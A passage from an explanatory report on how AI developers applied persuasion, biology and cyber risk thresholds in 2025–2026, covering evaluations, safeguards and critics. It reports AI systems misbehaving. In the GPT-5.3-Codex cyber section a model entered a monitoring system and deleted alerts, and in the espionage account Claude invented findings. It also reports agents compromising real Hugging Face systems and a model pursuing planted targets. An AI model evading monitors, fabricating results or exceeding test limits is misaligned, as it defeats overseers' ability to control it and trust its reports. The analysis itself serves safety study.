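In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect, at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Gemini 3 at 14.7 and Grok 4 at 11.8. The margins of error overlap, but an older Claude model had also come first in the first experiment. Claude's developer, which had no formal persuasion threshold, may therefore have had the most persuasive models in this comparison. Claude declined to argue its assigned side in only one conversation.

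The two largest studies differ on why chatbots persuade. Chen and colleagues used the same instructions about facts and evidence as Hackenburg's team and found no overall benefit. The instructions helped Claude and Grok but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11. Conversations in which the chatbot urged people to take a concrete step, such as calling a politician, were associated with larger changes of opinion, while those in which it cited more sources and numbers were not. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so the tactics may not have caused the difference.

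Shanghai AI Laboratory came closer to judging models against a threshold. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Yellow calls for stronger safeguards, and at red the laboratory would suspend development or release. Most of the models it tested were yellow for persuasion and manipulation because they influenced people effectively. None was yellow for cyberattacks, and no model reached the red zone for any risk.

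### Whether persuasion was really first

Persuasion was the first danger to reach Medium on OpenAI's scale, and it was also ahead of cyber in the Shanghai results from mid-2025. The later experiments suggest that OpenAI's ratings reflected more than a quirk of its tests. By August 2025, widely available chatbots could change more minds in one conversation than a campaign video could.

But a Medium rating did not require strong safeguards, and OpenAI had no direct way to test whether a model had the influence required for a High rating. Google's threshold is closer to those for biology and cyber because it is tied to severe harm, but Google still calls it exploratory, and its models had not come near the alert level in the published tests. It seems more accurate to say that persuasion was the first of these abilities to reach an ordinary human standard, and that developers never had a settled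 threshold for severe harm to compare it with.

Such a threshold is hard to set because the harm depends so much on the audience. One person with a capable model might carry out a cyberattack alone, but swinging an election also requires getting many voters to listen. Hackenburg and colleagues, who paid their participants, doubt that many people would choose to have long, demanding political conversations with a chatbot.

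## Biology, 2025: the first strong safeguards are switched on

In 2025 biology became the first domain in which developers switched on the lower-tier safeguards. Anthropic did so in May with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI followed with ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Google reported on 1 August that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had passed an alert threshold. None of the companies had established that its model could help a novice make a biological weapon.

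### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic's threshold applied to models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company concentrated on biology because a pandemic could do the most damage. It had judged its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below the threshold, but that model had already improved on some tests related to biological weapons.

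After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to give its next most advanced model ASL-3 protections even if it had not yet found them necessary. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company wanted the protections ready before it needed them and expected to improve them through use. The date of the flag therefore partly reflects this earlier decision.

The most direct test measured how much Claude helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to write a detailed plan. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans. The internet-only group scored 25 percent on average, people with Claude Sonnet 4 (a less capable model released alongside Opus 4) scored 42 percent, and people with Opus 4 scored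 63 percent.

Anthropic had decided beforehand that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, while five times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53 times, just within the acceptable range. If the internet group had averaged 22 percent instead of 25, the uplift would have been above 2.8, and in groups this small a three-point difference could easily be chance. The trial also could not have shown a fivefold uplift, because with the internet group at 25 percent, even perfect plans from the Opus 4 group would have counted as only fourfold. Every participant's plan, with or without Claude, contained critical failures.

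Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also spent three days questioning the model as an attacker might. They thought it substantially increased the risk at certain stages of acquiring a weapon, but it still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 was qualitatively different from any model they had tried.

In two long virology exercises, the model had to complete every part of a complex task related to obtaining a pathogen, without a human partner. Anthropic considered a score below 50 percent reassuring and a score above 80 percent a sign that the model had the abilities ASL-3 was meant for. Opus 4 scored 83 percent on one exercise and 72 percent on the other. Both scores count the model's best work over five attempts, so they overstate how reliably a user would get a correct answer.

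| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8 times; significant risk from 5 times | 2.53 times |
| First virology exercise | Reassuring below 50%; concerning above 80% | 83% |
| Second virology exercise | Same | 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above, but so was Sonnet 3.7 |
| Questions about biological weapons | Beat experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
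| Designing DNA that works and evades suppliers' screening | Success with at least one pathogen | No success |

Of these results, only the first virology exercise clearly passed a cutoff that Anthropic had set to distinguish Opus 4 from earlier models. Opus 4 did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7 on the weapons questions, although Anthropic considered the human grading of that test unreliable. A company that required proof of danger before adding protections could reasonably have released Opus 4 under the old ones.

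Anthropic's policy required stricter safeguards if a model reached the threshold, or if Anthropic had not established that the model was sufficiently far below it. Results from the planning trial and the virology exercises were too close to the threshold to establish this, so the company could not rule the capability out. It did rule out the next level up, which concerned help for state weapons programmes. Sonnet 4 scored lower on the planning trial and both exercises, and Anthropic released it under the older protections.

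In Perrigo's TIME article *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky." But he also said in the interview that the company's modelling suggested someone might be able to synthesise something like COVID with the model's help. The planning trial better supports his first, more cautious statement, since no participant produced a plan free of critical failures.

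Under the new safeguards, separate AI models checked users' requests and Claude's answers in real time and blocked a narrow class of dangerous information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic concentrated on long chains of assistance and did not try to hide individual facts that anyone could look up. To protect the model's weights, it introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. These measures were meant to stop criminals and terrorist groups, but Anthropic still considered itself vulnerable to attackers working for a national government.

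### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

On 17 July, nearly five months after warning that its models were close to the High threshold in biology, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could search the web, run code and complete multi-step tasks. OpenAI treated the agent as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, saying it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help novices create known threats. Fortune (2025) went further than OpenAI, reporting that the classification meant the agent could do this.

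OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explains the decision by cumulative progress. Each recent model had been only a little better than the one before, but enough small improvements could take a model over the threshold. This reasoning is sensible, because a company that compares each model only with its predecessor may never see a jump large enough to make it act.

It also means the flag did not mark a sudden change in ability. OpenAI had released an earlier model, o3, without High safeguards, and the agent performed about as well as o3 on many of the tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, found the agent better mainly on tasks that required combining information from several sources. On ten very hard biology questions, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. But SecureBio had deliberately chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, which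 favoured the agent.

OpenAI focused its tests on hands-on laboratory know-how, which it considered a likely bottleneck for novices. Someone with correct instructions may still fail because they don't recognise that a step has gone wrong. OpenAI couldn't easily watch novices at work, so it asked models to diagnose failed experiments and compared their answers with those of experienced biologists.

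| Test | Experts' scores | Models in July and August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors in published laboratory procedures (108 open-ended questions) | Median 42%; consensus 54% | All below the median |
| Unwritten knowledge and troubleshooting (multiple choice) | 80th percentile 63%; consensus 80% | All between the two |
| Virology troubleshooting with images (350 questions) | 40% in an easier version; 22.1% in a harder one | All above |
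| Correcting errors in unpublished procedures (156 open-ended questions, added for GPT-5) | 80th percentile 36.4% | GPT-5 highest, one point above o3 |

Compared with experts, the models did worst on open-ended questions about published procedures. With a score of 43 percent, OpenAI's o3 appeared for a while to have passed the median expert on these questions, but its score fell when the company did more to filter out results that the model might have obtained by finding the answers online.

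OpenAI also invited seven specialists in biosafety and biosecurity to use a version of the agent that did not refuse harmful requests. Each spent three to five hours with it, and they rated its work about 7.7 out of 10 on average. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, who already had laboratory experience. Inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgment, and some of the agent's mistakes could set even a partly trained person back by months. The specialists were most worried about a resourceful novice who kept trying.

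This evidence fits OpenAI's guarded wording. The agent could supply expert-level information, but the threshold was about novices, and OpenAI had not tested whether novices could use that information in a laboratory.

OpenAI could no longer argue that the agent was too weak to cause severe harm, so the case for releasing it depended on its safeguards. One system screened every conversation for biology and passed anything relevant to a second, slower model, which checked whether the answer was dangerous. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second model caught 84 percent of the material it was supposed to block. OpenAI also trained the agent to refuse dangerous biology requests and had people review suspicious accounts.

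### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and GPT-5, August 2025

A model reached Google's critical level for these weapons if it substantially increased the ability of someone with few resources to cause mass casualties, compared with not using generative AI. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published on 1 August, states that the model had enough technical knowledge in certain scenarios to pass the alert threshold below that level. Google had not determined whether the model had reached the critical level.

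Google relied mostly on the judgment of fifteen experts, eight from inside the company and seven from outside. They tested Deep Think on specific attack scenarios, then estimated how much it would improve an attacker's chances and how much time it would save. They disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without AI, but thought the model was substantially more helpful than web searches at some stages. Deep Think also scored higher than earlier Gemini models on every multiple-choice test of biology and chemistry that Google reported.

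Outside groups that tested the model separately were less impressed. In their interim results, they found that it was more capable than its predecessors but inconsistent, and that it made some errors only an expert would notice. A novice who misses such an error may waste weeks on a wrong instruction.

Google wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level, and it added safeguards before reaching a final conclusion. In practice, its position was close to Anthropic's in May, although its formal finding was only an alert.

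OpenAI released GPT-5 six days later and treated its reasoning version as High in biology. This claim was even weaker than the one about ChatGPT agent. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described the model as still "on the cusp" of the threshold and said OpenAI chose the rating mainly to be ready for future updates. SecureBio again found performance similar to o3's, slightly better on some tests and slightly worse on others.

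Three companies reached similar conclusions within a few months, which is some evidence that models were becoming more useful for this kind of work. But their judgments were not fully independent, because SecureBio helped design or run tests for both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Google used an early version of one of SecureBio's question sets. If those tests overstated the models' danger, they could have misled all three companies in the same way.

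### What the Virology Capabilities Test measures

All three companies used the question set that became the Virology Capabilities Test. Researchers from SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC carried out the study behind it, according to *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* (Chow, TIME, April 2025). Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which cover laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment fails. The full test has 279 questions, 172 of which require images, and leaves out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives a newer model's results.

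In the harder version, each question comes with several statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects every correct one and no incorrect ones. This helps explain why experts scored so low, even though each answered questions matched to their own speciality. Anthropic gives their average as 22.1 percent (OpenAI calls the same figure a median). In the easier version, where only one answer was correct, the human average was 40 percent.

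In SecureBio's results, 2025 models scored far above human experts. o3 scored 42.0 percent and GPT-5 41.4, compared with 22.6 for the experts. On a similar private test about dangerous human pathogens, o3 scored 58.3 percent, GPT-5 53.7 and the experts 30.8. xAI's Grok 4 was close behind GPT-5 on the pathogen test, at 51.4, so the ability was not confined to the companies that had issued warnings.

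These impressive scores can't explain why the flags appeared when they did. Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts, but Anthropic released it under its ordinary protections. GPT-4o had beaten the human average on the easier version, but OpenAI rated it Low for biological threats. By May 2025 Anthropic considered the test saturated, meaning it no longer helped distinguish models that might need stronger safeguards from those that did not.

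The test also measures only one part of what an attacker would need. A model that can explain why an experiment failed is useful to someone who can describe the failure accurately and then correct it, but a novice may be unable to do either.

### A trial in a real laboratory

The best evidence on that question comes from a randomized trial that began in June 2025, a month after Anthropic's flag. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported on 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. About half had studied biological sciences and a third had studied other technical subjects, so they are a reasonable match for the people Anthropic's threshold describes.

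Participants had access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and received goals but no instructions. Half could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The others could also use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Opus 4 was available from the start and GPT-5 from 7 August, about two weeks before the end.

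The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) did so, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant.

The secondary results were more favourable to AI. The AI group had higher success rates than the internet group on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, this gap was wider (80 percent against 63) and statistically significant. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

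Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the results, they combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely. They concluded that the benefit was probably modest.

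In Anthropic's planning trial, by comparison, people with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people without it. That trial graded written plans rather than success at a laboratory task, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Even so, the contrast suggests that a model helps less when a novice has to do the laboratory work than when the task is only to plan it.

Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. Some laboratory skills may be easier to learn by watching someone than by reading a chatbot's description.

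So few participants finished the core tasks that the main result is much weaker than the number of participants suggests. The researchers had planned for 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. The result is good evidence against a very large effect, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate one.

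The trial also did not require participants to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one continuous process, which made their work easier than an attacker's would be. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. A determined person might have got more out of the same models, and Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

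### Precaution and its critics

Anthropic argued for acting early because the closer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to test which side it is on, and a company that waits for certainty may release a dangerous model in the meantime. Kaplan also cited the scale of harm a biological attack could cause, telling Perrigo that most other terrorist methods might kill ten or a hundred people, whereas COVID had killed millions.

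By comparison, the drawbacks of the safeguards seemed modest. Anthropic expected to use somewhat more computing power and to block some legitimate questions, and it could remove the protections if further tests cleared the model. A more lasting difficulty is that biologists want many of the same abilities an attacker would, as Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) acknowledges. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore both planned exemptions for vetted researchers.

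Critics questioned whether the tests could support the flags. Three weeks after Opus 4's release, Ho and Berg (2025) asked in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* whether companies were measuring a model's potential to help amateurs develop biological weapons. Hong and colleagues cite that article in arguing that question-and-answer tests miss the hands-on skill needed to carry out a procedure. They add that experts write these questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or be able to recognise a wrong answer.

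The companies partly agreed. Anthropic called written trials much weaker stand-ins for real attempts, but still used a similar risk limit to be conservative. It was also unsure how much hands-on skill mattered. Most experts it surveyed thought such skill was important, but some thought people exaggerated how much of a barrier it was.

The laboratory trial gives some support to both views. More than half of the internet group grew cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a teacher. Very few people completed all the core tasks. Poor lab technique was one reason, but on one of the harder tasks the models also often gave participants incorrect designs and recommended the wrong materials. Better models could avoid those mistakes even if users were no more skilled, so the trial's result may not hold for models released since.

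The 2025 tests measured knowledge and planning much better than the capacity to cause harm, as critics said. That is a weak objection to the safeguards, because Anthropic and OpenAI had said openly that they were acting before they knew whether their models could cause such harm. As Perrigo pointed out, Anthropic made the judgment rather than a regulator, so the company could equally have decided that the evidence was too weak to act on.

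## Cyber, spring 2025 to spring 2026: from Google's alert to restricted release

Google's first warning was about cyber, although biology was the first domain to get strong safeguards. By 9 May 2025 the company had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an alert threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic flagged biology shortly afterwards, in the same month, and Google issued its own biological alert almost three months after its cyber alert.

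### Google's alert

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report. Critics said this broke commitments the company had made to the US government and at an international summit, according to Fortune (2025). In its first model card, dated 16 April, Google DeepMind gave no results on dangerous capabilities and promised a report soon. The results appear in the 9 May version of the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), so Google published the alert between those dates. The version that triggered the alert had been available since March.

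Google had two critical levels for cyber at the time. The autonomy level covered models that drastically cut the cost of complete attacks on poorly defended organisations. The uplift level covered models that helped with high-impact attacks, such as those on well-defended organisations or national infrastructure, and made them at least ten times cheaper than they were with the AI tools of 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for uplift only.

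The main test had about 50 challenges covering four skills: scouting a target, writing attack tools, using them, and staying hidden. Google set the hardest twelve at the level of experienced professionals and considered them representative of real attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved four of them. Google concluded that the model was below the critical level, but thought a revised version might reach it within months. The company promised to test more often and to speed up work on safeguards.

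Cyber came first in 2025 only if early warnings count. Google described its alert thresholds as "significantly below" the critical levels, so passing one was a warning about future models. Anthropic's biology flag, by contrast, led the company to put strong safeguards on a model it was about to release.

Later Gemini models kept passing the cyber alert without reaching the critical level.

| Model | Hardest challenges solved | Cyber | Biology |
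|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, spring 2025 | 4 of 12 | Alert | No alert |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | 4 of 12 | Alert | Alert |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 11 of 12 | Alert | No alert |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Not published | Alert | No alert |

The first two scores are not quite comparable, because Google DeepMind made a few of the challenges more realistic, and therefore harder, before testing Deep Think. Outside testers found Deep Think's cyber skills similar to those of earlier models.

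Gemini 3 Pro was a much bigger step, solving 11 challenges to the Gemini 2.5 models' six, according to Google DeepMind. It solved two of the 11 through an unintended shortcut, but Google's experts thought it could probably have solved them properly. In May, Google had cited failure on these challenges as its reason for ruling out the critical level. Now that Gemini 3 Pro could solve nearly all of them, Google relied instead on a newer set of 13 multi-stage simulated attacks, none of which the model completed.

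The newer set of challenges is a better test because the old ones covered single tasks, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw, whereas a real attacker has to link many tasks together. Google said it had commissioned the harder set because it expected the old one to become too easy.

Google had also redefined the critical level, which is a more serious problem for anyone following the trend. It dropped the requirement of a tenfold cut in cost and now required a model to provide enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google's published results don't show whether Gemini 3 Pro would have met the earlier definition.

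The biological alert did not last. Google's further analysis found that Deep Think had been below the critical level for biology, and under the revised framework Gemini 3 Pro did not cross even the alert threshold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the next model was better at cyber than Gemini 3 Pro but still below the critical level, and crossed no other alert threshold. Cyber was therefore the first domain to trigger an alert at Google and, by February 2026, the only one with an alert still in force.

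### OpenAI's approach to High, August to December 2025

OpenAI's models improved quickly on capture-the-flag challenges in the second half of 2025, from 27 percent for GPT-5 in August to 76 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, in November, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). A model needed to succeed only once in twelve attempts, so the scores indicate what a persistent attacker might achieve with it but provide little evidence of its reliability.

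OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) gives the model's ability to handle long tasks as one of the main reasons for its higher scores. Hacking tasks produce long logs, which can fill a model's context window (the amount of text it can work with at once). OpenAI had trained the model to use compaction, a technique for continuing a task across several windows, and allowed it up to ten windows in these tests. The ability to work for longer would help an attacker even if the model had learned nothing new about hacking.

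Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, saw no such improvement. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved nine of Irregular's 17 medium challenges and none of its six hard ones, while GPT-5 had solved 11 medium challenges and one hard one. But Irregular had too little time to experiment much with compaction. If compaction accounts for most of the gain, the two sets of results are compatible, and an outside tester without the right setup can badly underestimate a model.

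OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended against a High rating but asked for harder tests, faster work on safeguards, and more effort to ensure outside testers saw what a model could really do. OpenAI warned it expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future". On 10 December it said it was planning as though each new model could reach High.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex eight days later and judged that it also fell short of the High threshold. The decision depended on consistency, which OpenAI measured with CVE-Bench, a test using real flaws in web applications. The model gets only a general description of its task and has to probe each application from outside, without seeing the code. The CVE-Bench score is the success rate on a single attempt, unlike the capture-the-flag score. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) argues that even occasional mistakes, if they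 form a pattern, are incompatible with attacks on the scale that High describes.

Irregular's cost figures complicate that argument. For the challenges GPT-5.2-Codex could solve, the average cost per success, including failed runs, was $5.90 for finding and exploiting flaws and $32.80 for simulated attacks on networks. An attacker could afford many failures at those prices. Consistency still matters when failed attempts alert the defenders, but it matters less to someone who can try many targets and doesn't mind being noticed.

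### A reported espionage campaign, November 2025

In November 2025, while OpenAI was still rating its models below High, Anthropic reported that attackers had used Claude in a large operation. It said it had detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded.

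Anthropic estimated that AI agents did 80 to 90 percent of the work under human supervision, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Earlier reports of misuse had mostly described people asking chatbots for help with parts of an attack.

Some security researchers doubted the account because Anthropic was its only source and did not publish the technical traces other companies would need to look for the same intruders on their own networks. Critics also questioned how new the campaign was, because hackers had automated parts of their work for years and this group relied mostly on common tools.

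Anthropic said Claude often exaggerated its findings during the campaign and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. People had to check its results, which Anthropic described as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The 80 to 90 percent figure is the share of the work Claude did, not the difficulty of that work. People still chose the targets and decided when to proceed. The report therefore doesn't establish that Claude could run a whole operation against a well-defended target, one of the two ways a model can reach OpenAI's High level. But if the account is broadly right, a model was useful to serious attackers about five months before any developer raised a lower-tier flag in cyber. None of the test scores published that autumn could have shown this.

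### GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it had passed all three of the company's warning scores. The three results were not equally strong evidence. The capture-the-flag score had not improved, and the three-point gain on CVE-Bench amounts to about three extra successes in 102 attempts (34 problems, each run three times), which could easily be chance.

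The best evidence came from the Cyber Range, OpenAI's set of 15 scenarios on simulated networks. A model passes a scenario if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 scenarios, four more than GPT-5.2-Codex.

| Model | Release | Cyber Range scenarios passed | Irregular's multi-stage challenges solved | OpenAI's cyber decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 9 of 15 | Not reported | Below High |
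| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | 8 of 15 | None | Below High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 12 of 15 | None | Treated as High |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | 11 of 15 | 5 of 11 | Treated as High |

In one of OpenAI's test scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex noticed that a server was running a modified program, found a copy, worked out how it functioned and broke in. Earlier models had managed this only when OpenAI gave them key technical details. In another scenario, the model set off so many alarms that the test stopped it from finishing. It then found a way into the monitoring system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. OpenAI had not intended this to be possible, and the model failed the scenario after the company closed the gap.

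OpenAI lacked definitive evidence partly because the newer tests leave out much that a real attacker would face, as capture-the-flag challenges do. CVE-Bench covers only web applications, whose flaws are generally less useful to an attacker than flaws in an operating system. The simulated networks are tidier than real ones, so a way in is easier to find.

Irregular's results gave little support for a High rating. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86 percent of runs on its network attack challenges, compared with 68 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex. It was slightly worse than GPT-5.2-Codex at finding and exploiting flaws (72 percent compared with 75) and about the same at evading detection. GPT-5.2 Thinking, an older general-purpose model that OpenAI had not treated as High, matched or beat GPT-5.3-Codex in all three categories.

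Scores like these depend heavily on the setup. In December, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 79 percent on Irregular's network attack tests, but it scored 11 points lower when the company retested it for comparison. GPT-5.3-Codex also failed all of Irregular's multi-stage challenges, which come closest to a full operation. OpenAI's precautionary wording therefore fits the evidence.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the model as "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", according to Fortune (2026), although OpenAI wrote in the system card that it could not be certain of this.

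The High label led to a dispute within days. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards described in the company's own framework. Those safeguards are meant to stop a model with dangerous cyber skills from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and that a High cyber rating alone did not require the safeguards, but it admitted that the wording was ambiguous, Fortune (2026) reported. A company legally bound by its own framework has more reason to define its risk ratings precisely, and perhaps more reason to avoid giving a model a High rating.

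Despite the flag, anyone with an account could use the model's advanced cyber functions by default. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests, monitored its use, and sent some risky requests to a less capable model. People who often used the riskiest functions had to verify their identity. OpenAI reasoned that defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers, and that such abilities would soon be widespread anyway.

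A month later GPT-5.4 Thinking became the first general-purpose OpenAI model with these safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that the model passed one fewer Cyber Range scenario than GPT-5.3-Codex but solved five of Irregular's multi-stage challenges. It was still unreliable on those challenges, with an average success rate of only 11 percent. OpenAI again said it could not be certain that the model had High capabilities. But Irregular's result was the first from outside the company to suggest that an OpenAI model could manage longer operations, and it came after the flag.

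### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

By early 2026 every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, had published a safety framework that named advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that thresholds for these threats are hard to set and evaluate. Anthropic, a member, had no formal cyber threshold, but it restricted Claude Mythos Preview more tightly than OpenAI had restricted GPT-5.3-Codex.

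From April 2026, only selected partners could use the model, including large technology companies and organisations that maintain widely used software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws before other developers had a comparable model.

Anthropic based the decision largely on what the model had done with real software. It said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic also tested whether models could turn known flaws in Firefox into working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The test left out some of Firefox's defences, so the exploits would not have been enough to take over an ordinary user's computer.

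Outsiders could not check most of these findings at first. More than 99 percent of the flaws were still unfixed, so Anthropic withheld the details to keep attackers from using them. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in presenting its model as exceptionally capable. But such claims become easier to check over time, because the software's maintainers can confirm each flaw as they fix it.

If Anthropic's account is accurate, Mythos Preview could automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations, one of the abilities that define OpenAI's High level. The evidence is stronger than anything OpenAI published about GPT-5.3-Codex because it comes from software in real use. This may be the most important cyber finding of the period, but a list of formal flags would not include it.

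Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start, and expected another company to release a model with similar cyber skills in six to 18 months. Within about a month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had come close on a simulated corporate attack run by the UK AI Security Institute. It completed all 32 steps in two of ten runs, against three of ten for Mythos Preview, but with so few runs that difference means little. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 also did better on a range of capture-the-flag tasks. Neither result shows that GPT-5.5 could find unknown flaws in major software as Mythos Preview had. That skill had worried Anthropic most, and its lead there may have lasted longer.

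## Summer and autumn 2026: cyber reaches the upper tier before biology

By the summer of 2026 OpenAI had treated several models as High in cyber but had rated none Critical. On 6 August it concluded that it could no longer rule out Critical abilities in Astra, which was still in development, and on 1 September it announced that Astra had them. OpenAI's models had reached High in biology in July 2025, before they did in cyber, but none had reached Critical in biology by the end of November 2026.

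### The Hugging Face incident and the training pause

Earlier in the summer, OpenAI ran AI agents on ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks. During the test, the agents compromised real systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI later concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented this. Not all research runs had the same protection. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had focused on the internal uses and training runs it considered riskiest, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. Immediately after the incident, it stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then decided case by case what could resume.

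Astra was not involved, so the incident is evidence about how agents behave and how well a company contains them, but it is weak evidence of when a model reached a threshold. To study the behaviour, OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted tempting targets in the simulated security systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, went after those targets in 56 percent of tests with production safeguards switched off, while Astra never went after them.

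OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra after a few days of internal testing and expert assessment. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. A White House official said the company had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. In April, Anthropic had restricted who could use Claude Mythos Preview, but that model was already finished.

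On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This was the first time it had paused any part of its development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

The reason for the pause is less clear than the headlines suggested. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" and presented the incident and the Astra results as two separate reasons to slow down. Two weeks later, it wrote that it had paused after the incident to harden the systems used for training. The company gave no exact dates, so the pause may have begun before anyone suspected that Astra was Critical, and it can't be treated simply as a result of that rating.

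Under the new precautions, automated monitors had to watch all of Astra's work with tools and page staff if the model seemed to have crossed a critical security boundary. If the staff could not establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, OpenAI expected them to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. The pause was narrower than the full halt it had promised in 2025 for a Critical model, since smaller training runs continued under the new rules. By the time OpenAI formally classified Astra as Critical, it considered the safeguards good enough to release the model, so it never had to carry out the full halt.

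### The evidence for a Critical rating in cyber

A model reaches Critical in cyber if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI described Astra's abilities in terms close to the first criterion. It published the evidence in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, the day it released the model.

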